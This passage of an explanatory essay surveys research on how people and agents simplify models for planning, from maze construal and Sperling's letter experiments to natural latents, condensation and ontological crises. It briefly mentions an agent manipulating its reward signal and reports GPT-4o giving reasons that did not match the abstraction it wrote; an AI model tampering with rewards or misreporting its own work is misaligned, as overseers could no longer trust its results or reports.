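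Value-guided construal and the just-in-time planner often include the same obstacles. They differ when, for example, two routes look equally short and an obstacle blocks the left one near its end. Value-guided construal always includes that obstacle, because someone who ignored it might go left. The just-in-time planner includes it only if it tries the left route first, so it usually includes fewer obstacles overall.

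Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data using the version of value-guided construal that had fitted best. In a test of memory for obstacles, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.95, compared with 0.93 for value-guided construal. The gap was wider in the two experiments with hidden obstacles, where the just-in-time model's correlations were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

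They then designed a task in which the just-in-time model and value-guided construal made opposite predictions. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball but did not change which bucket it fell into. Others were in the ball's way only about half the time, but made a large difference to where it landed when they were. People remembered the first kind better, whereas value-guided construal implies that they should ignore the first kind and remember the second. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

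This is strong evidence that, in the ball task at least, people represent the objects their simulation touches, whether or not those objects change the answer. Chen and colleagues had to make their own adaptation of value-guided construal for falling balls, but an obstacle that can't affect the outcome has no value on any reading of the theory. The result may not extend to every kind of planning, because the scenes stayed still and in full view, only nearby objects could affect the ball, and few of them were relevant. Someone planning a route through her home town can't look at the streets as she plans, and may start from landmarks that were useful on earlier trips.

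### Searching less instead of representing less

An older view holds that people represent the whole task and save effort by considering fewer sequences of moves. On this view, a chess player knows where all the pieces are but thinks only a few moves ahead. Describing the task in less detail and planning fewer steps ahead can both save a great deal of effort. On a route with four options at each of ten steps, there are about a million sequences to consider. A planner who describes the route in two-step stretches, with four options for each stretch, has five choices to make and 1,024 sequences to consider, but misses some turnings. Planning only five steps ahead in full detail also leaves 1,024 sequences, but covers only half the route.

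Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, found signs of short-sighted planning when people searched mazes for a hidden exit. Participants could see the layout but had to bring each room into view to find out whether it contained the exit. In one maze, a compact room and a long room were equally far away and equally likely to contain the exit. Once the room was in view, the exit would be at most 2 steps away in the compact room but could be 6 steps away in the long one. A planner who minimises the expected number of steps has no preference, but about 70% of people tried the compact room first.

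A short-sighted planner would start with the compact room because it gives less weight to later steps. Suppose each room is 5 steps away, the rooms are 10 steps apart, and the exit is equally likely to be in either. If the exit is in the room the planner has opened, it is on average 1 step away in the compact room and 3 in the long one. Starting with the compact room takes $5 + \tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(10+3) = 12$ steps on average, and starting with the long one takes $5 + \tfrac12(3) + \tfrac12(10+1) = 12$. A planner that gives half weight to steps taken after leaving the first room gets 8.75 and 9.25 instead, so it leaves the long room for later.

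Across all 40 mazes in that experiment, the best short-sighted planner's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's first choices, compared with 0.49 for the optimal planner's. In a second experiment with larger mazes, a planner that misjudged probabilities had the highest correlation, so a short horizon may not fully explain people's choices. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues add in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* that no single search method is best everywhere. For example, always exploring the most promising option first is nearly optimal only in some circumstances.

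None of this shows that people represent the full task. Kryven and colleagues compared planners that differed in how they valued future steps, but didn't test any of them against construal. Ho and colleagues regard limited search and construal as complementary, since a person can choose a simplified representation and then search only part of it. In their recall study, the two search methods they tried predicted almost nothing that value-guided construal had not already explained, which is the evidence against limited search as a complete account.

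People may also keep a construal for too long. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) propose that switching to a different construal takes effort, beyond the effort of keeping track of its details. This would help explain functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of an object. A person who needs a hammer may overlook a heavy torch because she has already construed it as a source of light.

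### Attention spreads to neighbouring obstacles

In Ho's model, representing two relevant obstacles takes the same effort whether they are side by side or at opposite ends of the maze. Visual attention, however, depends on how close objects are to each other. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the awareness ratings and found that an obstacle's neighbours affected people's awareness of it.

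They ranked the other six obstacles by their distance from a given one and used people's awareness of each to predict their awareness of that one. Someone who was very aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of those next to it and less aware of those far away. The coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest obstacles and −0.13 for the two farthest. The effect remained after they allowed for how relevant each obstacle was. Eye movements can't explain it, because it also appeared in a new experiment with 35 people, in which eye tracking confirmed that they mostly kept their gaze on the centre of the maze.

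People can also direct attention to the left or right half of what they see. When most of the relevant obstacles were on one side, awareness ratings were closer to the predictions of value-guided construal. In the new experiment, people also solved these mazes faster and with fewer wasted steps. Placing the relevant obstacles in the top or bottom half had no consistent effect. Some people favoured one side even when the relevant obstacles were evenly spread.

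da Silva Castanheira and colleagues therefore added a "spotlight" to the model. It takes the original probability that an obstacle is in the construal and averages it with the mean probability of its neighbours within three squares. A relevant obstacle with a probability of 1 drops to 0.5 if all its neighbours are irrelevant, and an irrelevant obstacle rises from 0 to 0.5 if its only neighbour is relevant. The new model fitted the ratings better in all three sets of data. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. On one-sided mazes the original model did at least as well.

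The spotlight changes the model's predictions more than it changes the theory. The planner still separately counts the effort of representing each obstacle and finds the best set, and the blurring comes afterwards. If attention limits the choice of construal from the start, the arrangement of the obstacles should affect the effort, so that two relevant obstacles close together take less effort to represent than two far apart. A person might then include an irrelevant obstacle because leaving it out would take more effort than including it.

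Neither version fits easily with the finding that people solved a maze faster when their awareness differed more from the predictions of value-guided construal. The participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with little deviation from the best route, so there was little variation in performance to explain. But if a better construal makes planning easier, one would expect the opposite. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other influences, such as having the relevant obstacles on one side, affect both awareness and speed.

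### Inferring attention from actions

An observer can sometimes work out what a person was attending to without asking. Suppose half of all drivers attend to ice on the road. Drivers who attend to the ice cross it one time in twenty, and the rest cross it half the time. If a driver crosses the ice, the probability that he wasn't attending to it rises from 1/2 to 10/11.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They assume that a driver chooses a construal $C$ in situation $s$ with probability

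$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{\mathrm{VOR}(s,C) + H(s,C)},$$

where $H$ is a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object, whatever their value. The driver then follows the best plan for that construal. Given a record of someone's driving, the method finds the biases that make the record most probable, adding up over all the construals the driver might have had.

The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, tries to infer what people want on the assumption that they see everything relevant. Under that assumption, a driver who crosses ice must like it, or at least not mind it. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then used the usual method to explain the driver's behaviour with a reward for driving on it. The resulting model was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver had crossed two icy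 patches about equally often, but the model mostly avoided one of them. No reward of the kind they allowed could reproduce the driver's failure to notice the ice.

In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers in a small grid world, the new method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large in this world that almost every driver represents the cars, whatever their bias, so their behaviour shows little about that bias. The method also worked on 215 simulated drivers in traffic scenes from real recordings, with 12 minutes of driving from each.

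All these drivers followed the model that the method assumes, and Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on people to later work. Real drivers change their construals as they go, and an observer seldom knows exactly what they want. A driver who noticed the ice and decided to risk it would take the same path as one who never saw it. Asking the driver might show whether he noticed it, if his report is a good guide to what he represented.

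### Never represented, or never reported?

Someone who gives an obstacle a low awareness rating may never have represented it, or may have forgotten it before being asked. The just-in-time model allows for both, since it drops obstacles that are no longer needed. The experiments with hidden obstacles avoid relying on memory, because a person who never uncovers an obstacle can't have used its position in a plan.

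da Silva Castanheira and colleagues compared the different measures. Obstacles with high awareness ratings in one group of people were usually the ones that another group remembered accurately (a correlation of 0.86) or uncovered with the mouse (0.76). For mazes, then, reports are a fairly good guide to which obstacles people represent on average. The figures compare averages for each obstacle, so they don't show whether one person's rating on one occasion is accurate.

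They also argue that this kind of planning probably depends on conscious representations. Early stages of vision may keep many possibilities open at once, such as several slightly different angles for the same line. Planning ahead from every possibility would multiply an already large number of sequences. It therefore helps to settle on one version of the scene first, and they think consciousness provides it. If they are right, an obstacle that never reached awareness could not have been part of the plan. They didn't test this in their experiments, but they suggest that later studies could check whether cues that people don't consciously see affect their plans.

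The psychologist George Sperling found a way to separate what people had seen from what they could report. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), he showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. When he asked for all the letters, they could name only just over four of the twelve, though they often insisted they had seen more. He then played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters vanished to tell them which row to report. They could now name about three of the four letters in that row.

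The participants didn't know in advance which row the tone would pick, so if they could name three letters from the chosen row, they must have had about three available from every row, or nine in all. An examiner uses the same reasoning when she tests a student on one random chapter to estimate how much of the book he knows. When Sperling delayed the tone by a second, the advantage of reporting only one row almost disappeared. Most of the information lasted long enough for people to report any one row, but not all three.

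The cued report contains less information than the full one. If each letter is equally likely to be any of 20 consonants, it carries 4.3 bits, so three letters carry 13 bits and four carry 17. Sperling learned more from the shorter report because he chose what to ask for after the letters had disappeared.

In the maze studies, people answered questions about obstacles many seconds after seeing them, when any brief visual memory would have faded. An obstacle they had forgotten may therefore have been available to them for a moment, but it would belong to the construal only if they had used it in planning. A failure to report an obstacle shows only that at least one of three things happened: it wasn't present in the visual system, the person didn't use it in planning, or they forgot it before being asked.

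### The speckled hen

Philosophers discussed a related puzzle before Sperling's experiment. After glancing at a hen with 48 speckles, you can say that you saw many speckles but not how many. The puzzle is whether your experience contained exactly 48. Roderick Chisholm discussed the case in *The Problem of the Speckled Hen* (1942) and credited it to Gilbert Ryle, who had put it to A. J. Ayer.

A person who glances at a speckled hen usually can't tell how many speckles it has. This was a problem for philosophers who held that seeing puts us in direct contact with "sense data", mental items that are exactly as they appear. If the sense datum had 48 speckles, there was a fact about your own experience that you couldn't discover by having it. Ayer accepted the alternative, that the sense datum had many speckles but no particular number of them, though it is hard to make sense of such an object.

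The second option is less strange if experience is a description of the hen instead of a picture with speckles of its own. A witness can say that several cars stood outside the bank without specifying how many. Similarly, the visual system could represent the hen's plumage with a texture variable whose value is "densely speckled". This would be a coarse-graining, since hens with 47, 48 and 49 speckles would all get the same value.

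This answer removes the paradox but doesn't show that experience is coarse. Sperling's participants could name particular letters from any row, so they must have had more than a general impression of "letters" when the tone sounded. It is still unclear whether they experienced all those letters as particular letters or the tone turned stored information into experience for one row only.

### Is experience richer than report?

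The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, what an experience is like for the person having it, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. He argues that people can experience more than they can access, a claim known as overflow. Sperling's participants said they had seen all the letters, and their responses to the tone showed that details of nearly all the letters were briefly available. Block infers that they experienced the letters in detail but that most of these experiences never reached the system that controls report.

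In 2003 Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme showed people eight rectangles, removed them, and then showed them again, sometimes with one rotated. People could keep track of about four. If a cue pointed to one of the positions while the screen was empty, they did well on nearly all eight, even when the cue came more than a second after the rectangles disappeared. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) lists further kinds of evidence that supporters of overflow rely on, including people's knowledge of the general properties of things they weren't attending to. In 2014, for example, Zohar Bronfman and colleagues found that people memorising letters from one row could also judge whether the colours of the other rows were varied or similar, without remembering fewer letters.

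Critics accept these results but deny that they show overflow. Sid Kouider and colleagues suggest that people experience the other rows only in fragments, as shapes that look roughly like letters, and wrongly assume that they saw each letter clearly. In an experiment based on Sperling's, people often took distorted letters for real ones. The colour study is open to a similar reply, because "the colours vary" is a coarse description that can be true of someone's experience even if they don't experience the colour of each letter. Ian Phillips argues that the tone sounds so soon after the letters that it may affect what people experience, in which case they never experienced the rows it didn't pick in detail.

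Another criticism is that "access" is ambiguous. Participants could have reported any of the letters if the right tone had sounded, so each letter was accessible in one sense, though no one could access them all. If being accessible in this sense is enough for access consciousness, Sperling's experiment is not an example of experience without access. Block needs a stricter sense, in which information counts as accessed only once it has reached the system for reasoning and report. His critics can then ask what reason there is, apart from participants' general claim to have seen all the letters, to call the information conscious before it gets there.

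Researchers have tried to study experience without asking people for reports. Some activity at the front of the brain then disappears, which suggests that it had more to do with introspection and action than with the change in what people saw. But as *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* points out, a person who isn't reporting may still be thinking about what she sees. An experiment that ruled out every effect of a state on thought and behaviour would also remove the evidence that the state was conscious. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett made a stronger version of this objection in 2011, arguing that science could never confirm or refute a theory of experiences that nobody can access.

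Sperling's result shows that people briefly have more information than they can report, so failing to report something doesn't safely show that it was never represented. Block's conclusion that experience is rich also requires trusting people when they say they saw all the letters, even though they are often wrong about the details. Their claim is some evidence, but a person would also say "I saw them all" if she had seen a few letters clearly and seen only that the rest were letters.

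### Ineffability as lost information

Even an experience that people can report may be hard to put into words. In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (2024), Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues treat this as a loss of information. They define the richness of a state $X$ as its entropy $H(X)$, and its ineffability relative to a report $Y$ as $H(X \mid Y)$, the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the report.

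Suppose you see one of 1,024 equally likely shades of colour, which takes 10 bits to specify. Your memory distinguishes only 256 shades, each covering four of the originals, so you lose 2 bits. You then choose one of 16 colour words, each covering 16 of the remembered shades, and lose another 4. The word conveys the remaining 4 bits. A listener may lose more if she draws the line between "blue" and "green" in a different place. Ji and colleagues therefore argue that people communicate their experiences better when their minds work in similar ways.

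People may lose detail from an experience before they describe it. One explanation is that networks of neurons settle into stable patterns, called attractors. A ball released anywhere on a slope rolls into the nearest hollow, and its final position no longer shows where it started. If working memory behaves like this, many slightly different experiences will end in the same pattern. This coarse-graining would happen without anyone choosing it, and putting the experience into words removes still more detail.

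The account explains why a description leaves out part of an experience without assuming that experience is beyond science, but it doesn't explain why there is an experience at all. A digital thermometer that rounds to the nearest degree also loses information between its sensor and its display, and nobody concludes from this that it has feelings.

The measure also depends on which report the person gives. Someone who names four of Sperling's twelve letters leaves out eight, or about 35 bits. She could have named most of the letters in any row if the tone had cued it, but she can't convey the whole display at once. A stronger kind of ineffability would be a difference between two experiences that no question, however well timed, could reveal. Block's view allows for such differences, while Cohen and Dennett would deny that they mean anything. Calculating $H(X \mid Y)$ can't settle this disagreement,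 because a researcher must first decide which states count as different values of $X$. She could take the states from brain recordings, but she would still have to decide which differences between brain states are differences in experience.

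## Using models at several levels together

The people in the maze experiments made one simplified model of one task, but in everyday life people keep several models of the same thing and move between them. A traveller uses a street map to find her hotel and a globe to see why her flight from London to Tokyo passes near the North Pole. In the web version of their work that MIRI published, Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem this creates for a bounded reasoner, whose limited computing power forces it to use its less accurate models most of the time. It has to decide when to turn to a more accurate model, and it has to translate between models that don't line up perfectly and may contradict each other.

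Some contradictions are harmless. The street map shows the ground as flat and the globe shows it as curved, but the traveller knows the map is an approximation and can ignore the difference within a city. But if the map shows a bridge where a satellite photograph shows only water, at least one of them needs correcting. Rosas's rule for moving to a finer description doesn't cover these cases, because it concerns a learner who replaces one description with the next, while the traveller keeps using both.

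### Why Bayesian updating offers little help

Standard Bayesian reasoning treats models as rival hypotheses and gives more probability to those that predict well. Suppose a coarse weather model gives rain a probability of 50% every day, while a detailed model accurately gives it 90% on half the days and 10% on the others. Each day's weather then favours the detailed model by 0.53 bits on average. After 20 days the odds have typically moved in its favour by a factor of about 1,600, and the reasoner will almost ignore the coarse model. But these probabilities don't take running time into account, and if the detailed model takes six hours to run, it can't help the reasoner decide whether to take an umbrella now.

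A reasoner who updates the probabilities of her models, and averages their forecasts weighted by those probabilities, is guaranteed never to do much worse than any one of them. Suppose we score forecasts by a penalty in bits, so that giving a probability of 1/2 to what happens adds 1 bit and giving it 1/4 adds 2. If she gave a model a probability of 1/8 at the start, her total penalty will exceed that model's by at most 3 bits, however many forecasts she makes. To take the average, though, she has to run every model for every forecast, including the one that needs the most computation.

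She may not be able to run them at all. MIRI points out that Bayesian testing requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to each observation. If she can't work out what her equations for the atmosphere imply about tomorrow, she can't tell how much rain should change her confidence in them. The usual theory, like the guarantees for AIXI, also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. If none is, as is always the case when every model is a simplification, the probabilities may swing between models forever, and estimates of hidden variables may be badly wrong.

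### One delivery at two levels

In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) work out when an agent can plan with a high-level theory and rely on the result at the low level. They use the situation calculus, a logical language in which every situation results from a sequence of actions. A theory in this language lists what is true at the start, when each action is possible, and what each action changes. They connect a high-level and a low-level theory of the same agent with a refinement mapping, which assigns each high-level action a program of low-level actions that carries it out, and each high-level fact a low-level condition under which it is true.

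In their example, an agent has to take shipment 123 from a warehouse to a café. Route A leads from the warehouse to a junction, and routes B and C lead from the junction to the café. Priority shipments can't use route B. The low-level theory has a more detailed map, in which each route passes through a different stop. It also includes road closures and the weather, and it rules out driving to the stop on route B in bad weather or with an express shipment. The mapping is as follows:

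| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Take a route | Take a road to the stop on that route, then a road to its end |
| Deliver the shipment | Unload it, then get a signature |
| "The shipment has priority" | The weather is bad or the shipment is express |
| "Delivery is complete" | Unloading is complete and the agent has a signature |

The high-level theory implies that the agent can complete the delivery by taking route A, taking route C and delivering the shipment. At the low level, this three-step plan becomes six steps: taking roads a, b, f and g, unloading, and getting the signature.

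The agent can rely on such plans if the high-level theory is a sound abstraction of the low-level one, meaning that every way the world could be according to the low-level theory matches some way it could be according to the high-level theory. The matching is a kind of bisimulation, in which the same high-level facts hold in both, a high-level action is possible exactly when the agent can run the low-level program for it, and the resulting situations match again.

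Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if a sound high-level theory implies that a plan will reach a goal, then the low-level theory implies that some way of carrying out the plan will reach it. An agent with complete low-level information can also work out the details of one high-level action at a time, without having to revise earlier choices. For a plan with six actions and five ways of carrying out each, that means checking at most 30 options instead of 15,625 combinations.

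They also give a test for soundness. The high-level theory's starting facts must be true when translated. Its conditions for each action must hold exactly when the agent can run the corresponding program, both at the start and after any series of high-level actions. Its account of what each action changes must be correct. The delivery example passes, but it would fail if every road from the stop on route C to the café were closed, because the high-level theory would still allow route C.

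A sound abstraction can leave out facts that matter. In the low-level theory, shipment 123 is express, so the agent can't take it along route B. The high-level theory doesn't specify whether the shipment has priority, so it leaves open a plan that uses routes A and B. The agent will still avoid this plan if it acts only on plans that it can prove will work from the high-level theory. The abstraction becomes complete as well as sound if the high-level theory also includes the fact that the shipment has priority and a full list of which places each route connects. Any question about high-level plans that can be answered from the low-level theory can then be answered from the high-level theory too.

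This partly answers the question of when to switch levels. If the agent can prove from the high-level theory that a plan works, it needs the low-level theory only to fill in the steps. If the high-level theory doesn't settle a question, such as whether the shipment can take route B, the agent may have a reason to look at the details. But the approach doesn't cover models that are useful despite being slightly wrong. A theory in which every delivery takes 30 minutes would be unsound if one trip took 31, even if the difference didn't matter to anyone.

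### Asking a language model for an abstraction

The test for soundness applies to an abstraction that someone has already written. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write them. They gave it a detailed planning problem in a standard formal language and a purpose in plain English, such as ignoring the differences between kinds of transport and accommodation. They wrote 35 new problems of four types and ran each one five times. Human experts then scored how well the model had made the changes that the purpose required. Averaging the scores over the problems of each type gives:

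| Type of abstraction | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a detail | Ignore the view from a hotel room | 99.7% |
| Merging alternative actions | "Book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 97% |
| Merging a sequence of actions | Entering a username and then a password becomes "log in" | 80% |
| Merging alternative sequences | Preparing and giving a workshop, on campus or online, becomes one action | 61% |

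For all but the first type, these scores come from prompts that included a worked example. Without one, the score for merging alternative actions fell to 91%.

GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at merging the facts that go with them. It might create the action "log in" but fail to replace the two facts about a valid username and a valid password with the single fact "logged in". In most tests with sequences, it still merged the actions correctly, and a planning program found the right high-level plan. The reasons it gave for its choices sometimes didn't match the abstraction it had written.

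Banihashemi and colleagues didn't ask the model for a refinement mapping or formally check that its abstractions were sound. A high score therefore means experts approved of the abstraction, which is weaker evidence than a proof that its plans would work at the low level. The model is also much less capable than those of 2026, so we can infer little from the results about how newer models would do.

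### Information that matters far away

In these tests, a person chose the purpose of each abstraction. The researcher John Wentworth instead looks for good abstractions in the structure of the world. According to Wentworth, an abstraction usually summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away" from it.

A litre of air in a bottle contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. The exact motion of one molecule strongly affects the molecules around it. But collisions quickly scramble such details, and a pressure gauge or thermometer across the bottle responds only to the overall pressure and temperature. These few numbers are almost all that matters about the molecules at a distance. The same is true over time, since knowing the motion of one molecule now doesn't help predict the state of the gas tomorrow.

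Wentworth's summaries can be much smaller than predictive states, because they leave out whatever has no noticeable effect at a distance. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same ones.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of the idea. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if it meets two conditions. One is mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once you know $\Lambda$:

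$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

The other condition is redundancy, meaning that either set of observations is enough to work out $\Lambda$. The conditional entropies $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$ must both be zero, or close to zero for an approximate natural latent.

Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let $X_1$ be the first 500 flips and $X_2$ the rest. If the first half contains 400 heads, you should expect many heads in the second half too. But if you already knew the bias, you would learn nothing more about the second half from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition. It also approximately meets the redundancy condition, because you can estimate it from either half. If the probability of heads is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$, which is at most about 0.022.

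The bias is natural over the two halves but not over individual flips, because one flip gives very little evidence about it. Even with two halves the fit is only approximate, because a bias can have endless decimal places and 500 flips give only the first one or two. You could round the bias to a value you could usually work out from either half, but the halves would then not be quite independent given the rounded value. An unusually high count in one half would be evidence that the true bias was near the top of its rounded range, and so that the count in the other half would be high too.

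Temperature is approximately natural over well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any part, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one part gives you almost no further information about those in another.

Some observations have no natural latent. Suppose two friends look at the same fair coin, and each misreports it one time in ten. Their reports are correlated, and knowing how the coin landed makes them independent. But each report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the coin fails the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity that you can calculate from either set of observations accounts for all the dependence between the two sets. The friends' reports have no such quantity.

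### When two agents can translate their concepts

Their main result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may use completely different latent variables. It rests on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- They give the same probabilities to everything that might happen in those parts.
- Each agent's latent variable makes the two parts independent.

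Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever he has chosen, if and only if hers is natural.

The exact case has a short proof. Because Alice's latent variable is natural, she can calculate it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two answers always agree. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two answers are independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Alice's variable therefore has just one possible value for each value of Bob's.

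For the converse, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ itself as his latent variable. The assumptions allow this because once $X_1$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Alice's variable must then be one Bob can calculate from $X_1$. He could equally have chosen $X_2$, so she needs a variable he can calculate from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In the coin example, Alice might keep track of the bias while Bob memorises the first 500 flips. Bob can estimate the bias from his record, but Alice can't reconstruct his record from the bias. Translation is guaranteed in both directions only if both variables are natural.

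The theorem also holds when its conditions are only approximately true. Suppose Carol thinks a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results usually agree, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem implies that someone who knew the exact bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

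The guarantee is only that a translation exists, and Alice and Bob still have to work out which of their words or internal variables correspond. It also requires that they make the same predictions, so it doesn't cover the contradictory models that Demski and Garrabrant describe, except where those models agree closely enough about the two parts in question.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single summary of what several things have in common, but a reasoner usually needs concepts at many levels. Condensation, a theory by the researcher Sam Eisenstat, describes how to organise them. Demski explains it in a review, *Condensation*, using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook whose label lists any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible.

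Suppose visitors may ask about fluid mechanics, which takes 30 pages to explain, or population dynamics, which takes 25. Both answers also need the same 20 pages on differential equations. There are at least three ways to arrange the pages:

| Arrangement | Pages for fluid mechanics | Pages for population dynamics | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 75 | 75 | 75 |
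| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Three notebooks, with the equations in their own | 50 | 45 | 75 |

The last arrangement is never worse than the others, and it keeps differential equations separate, as a textbook would. Ordinary compression is designed only to shorten the whole record, and a reader usually has to unpack all of it to answer a single question. In *Condensation and relevance*, a follow-up to his review, Demski uses "local relevance" to mean that typical questions need only a small part of the stored information.

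In the mathematical version, latent variables replace notebooks and entropy replaces page counts. The score for a set of questions can never be lower than the joint entropy of their answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this limit for every set of questions. This is possible only if each answer determines all the shared variables that contribute to it, a requirement much like the redundancy condition.

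*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes 36 points on a plane that form four clusters of roughly the same shape, with the clusters arranged in two groups. One model predicts each point from all the points before it. This works well for questions about the first few points, but a question about a late point requires all the earlier ones. A model with separate variables for the shared shape, the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster does well on most sets of questions. It isn't perfect, because one point gives only a rough idea of where the centre of its cluster is.

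Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same data must agree in a certain sense. Any concept, taken together with all the more general ones that apply to the same questions, is determined by its counterpart in the other condensation. In the example of the points, two people would agree on each cluster together with its group and the shared shape, though they might divide the information between these levels differently. A weaker result holds for nearly perfect condensations. The summary shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one variable contains everything the observations share. Condensation also has variables for details specific to one observation, which natural latents leave out.

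### Do the right levels depend on the reasoner's purposes?

One objection to these theories is that a good level of description depends on what someone wants to do. A traveller who needs a bed can treat hotels and Airbnbs as the same, but a city official who licenses them has to distinguish them. In their work with GPT-4o, Banihashemi and colleagues note that a planning problem generally has several abstractions, each suited to a different purpose. One of their problems describes hotel rooms by type and view. An abstraction that ignores the view still includes the action of converting a single room into a double, while one that ignores the type doesn't.

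Concepts also change over time. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people split, merge and rename them as their explanations change, so concepts are not simply "out there" with fixed boundaries.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest why minds with different purposes might still converge. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for how two parts of the world are related. Anyone who wants to predict one part of a gas from another, for whatever reason, therefore needs at least the information in its temperature. Someone with little room to store or pass on information will tend to keep that and not much else. Condensation supports a similar reply. At the information desk, the arrangement with three notebooks is at least as good as the others for every set of questions, so it doesn't matter which questions visitors ask most often.

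These replies show that purposes may matter less than they seem to, but purposes still matter because someone has to choose the questions. In *Condensation*, Demski acknowledges that dividing observations into variables imposes a conceptual frame. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations. This division matters because the coin's bias is a natural latent for two halves of 500 flips but not for single flips. A reasonable conclusion is that purposes determine which parts of the world a reasoner tries to relate, and the world then determines whether those parts have a natural latent. For example, temperature is hard to avoid for anyone who studies gases, while "accommodation" is useful mainly to people who need somewhere to stay.

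Some evidence also suggests that concepts converge in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. This evidence doesn't show that natural latents are the reason for the convergence. People have similar bodies and needs, and many neural networks learn from text and pictures that people made, so shared purposes could explain some of the agreement.

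### When a better model has no place for the goal

An agent may use a high-level description to state its goals as well as to make predictions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when the agent then replaces its model. Suppose its designers give it a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. It now predicts better but has no clear way to tell how well a situation meets its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what exists.

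A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, as Hutter did with AIXI's rewards. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers usually care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might manipulate it.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. For each state of the new model, the agent finds a probability distribution over the corresponding states of the old one. It then values the new state at the average value of those old states. The agent also needs a translation in the opposite direction, and it adjusts the two until either model can be used in place of the other. For example, if it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the predicted state back, it should get nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model.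 The two models should also predict the same observations.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best translation his program found, with probabilities rounded. The last column adds a different goal, standing in the old location 2.

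| New location | Old location | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, evenly | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal, and the agent should still go to the right end. This case is easy because, in both models, the agent can see when it has reached that end. With the other goal, the translation gives the middle location half the value of location 2. That might be a sensible compromise, but it depends on how well the two models match, and nothing in the original goal implies that the middle location has any value.

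De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. Later work has also tried to define translation between models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), for example, defines a "linear ontology translation" as a linear map that recovers one model's description of things exactly from another's.

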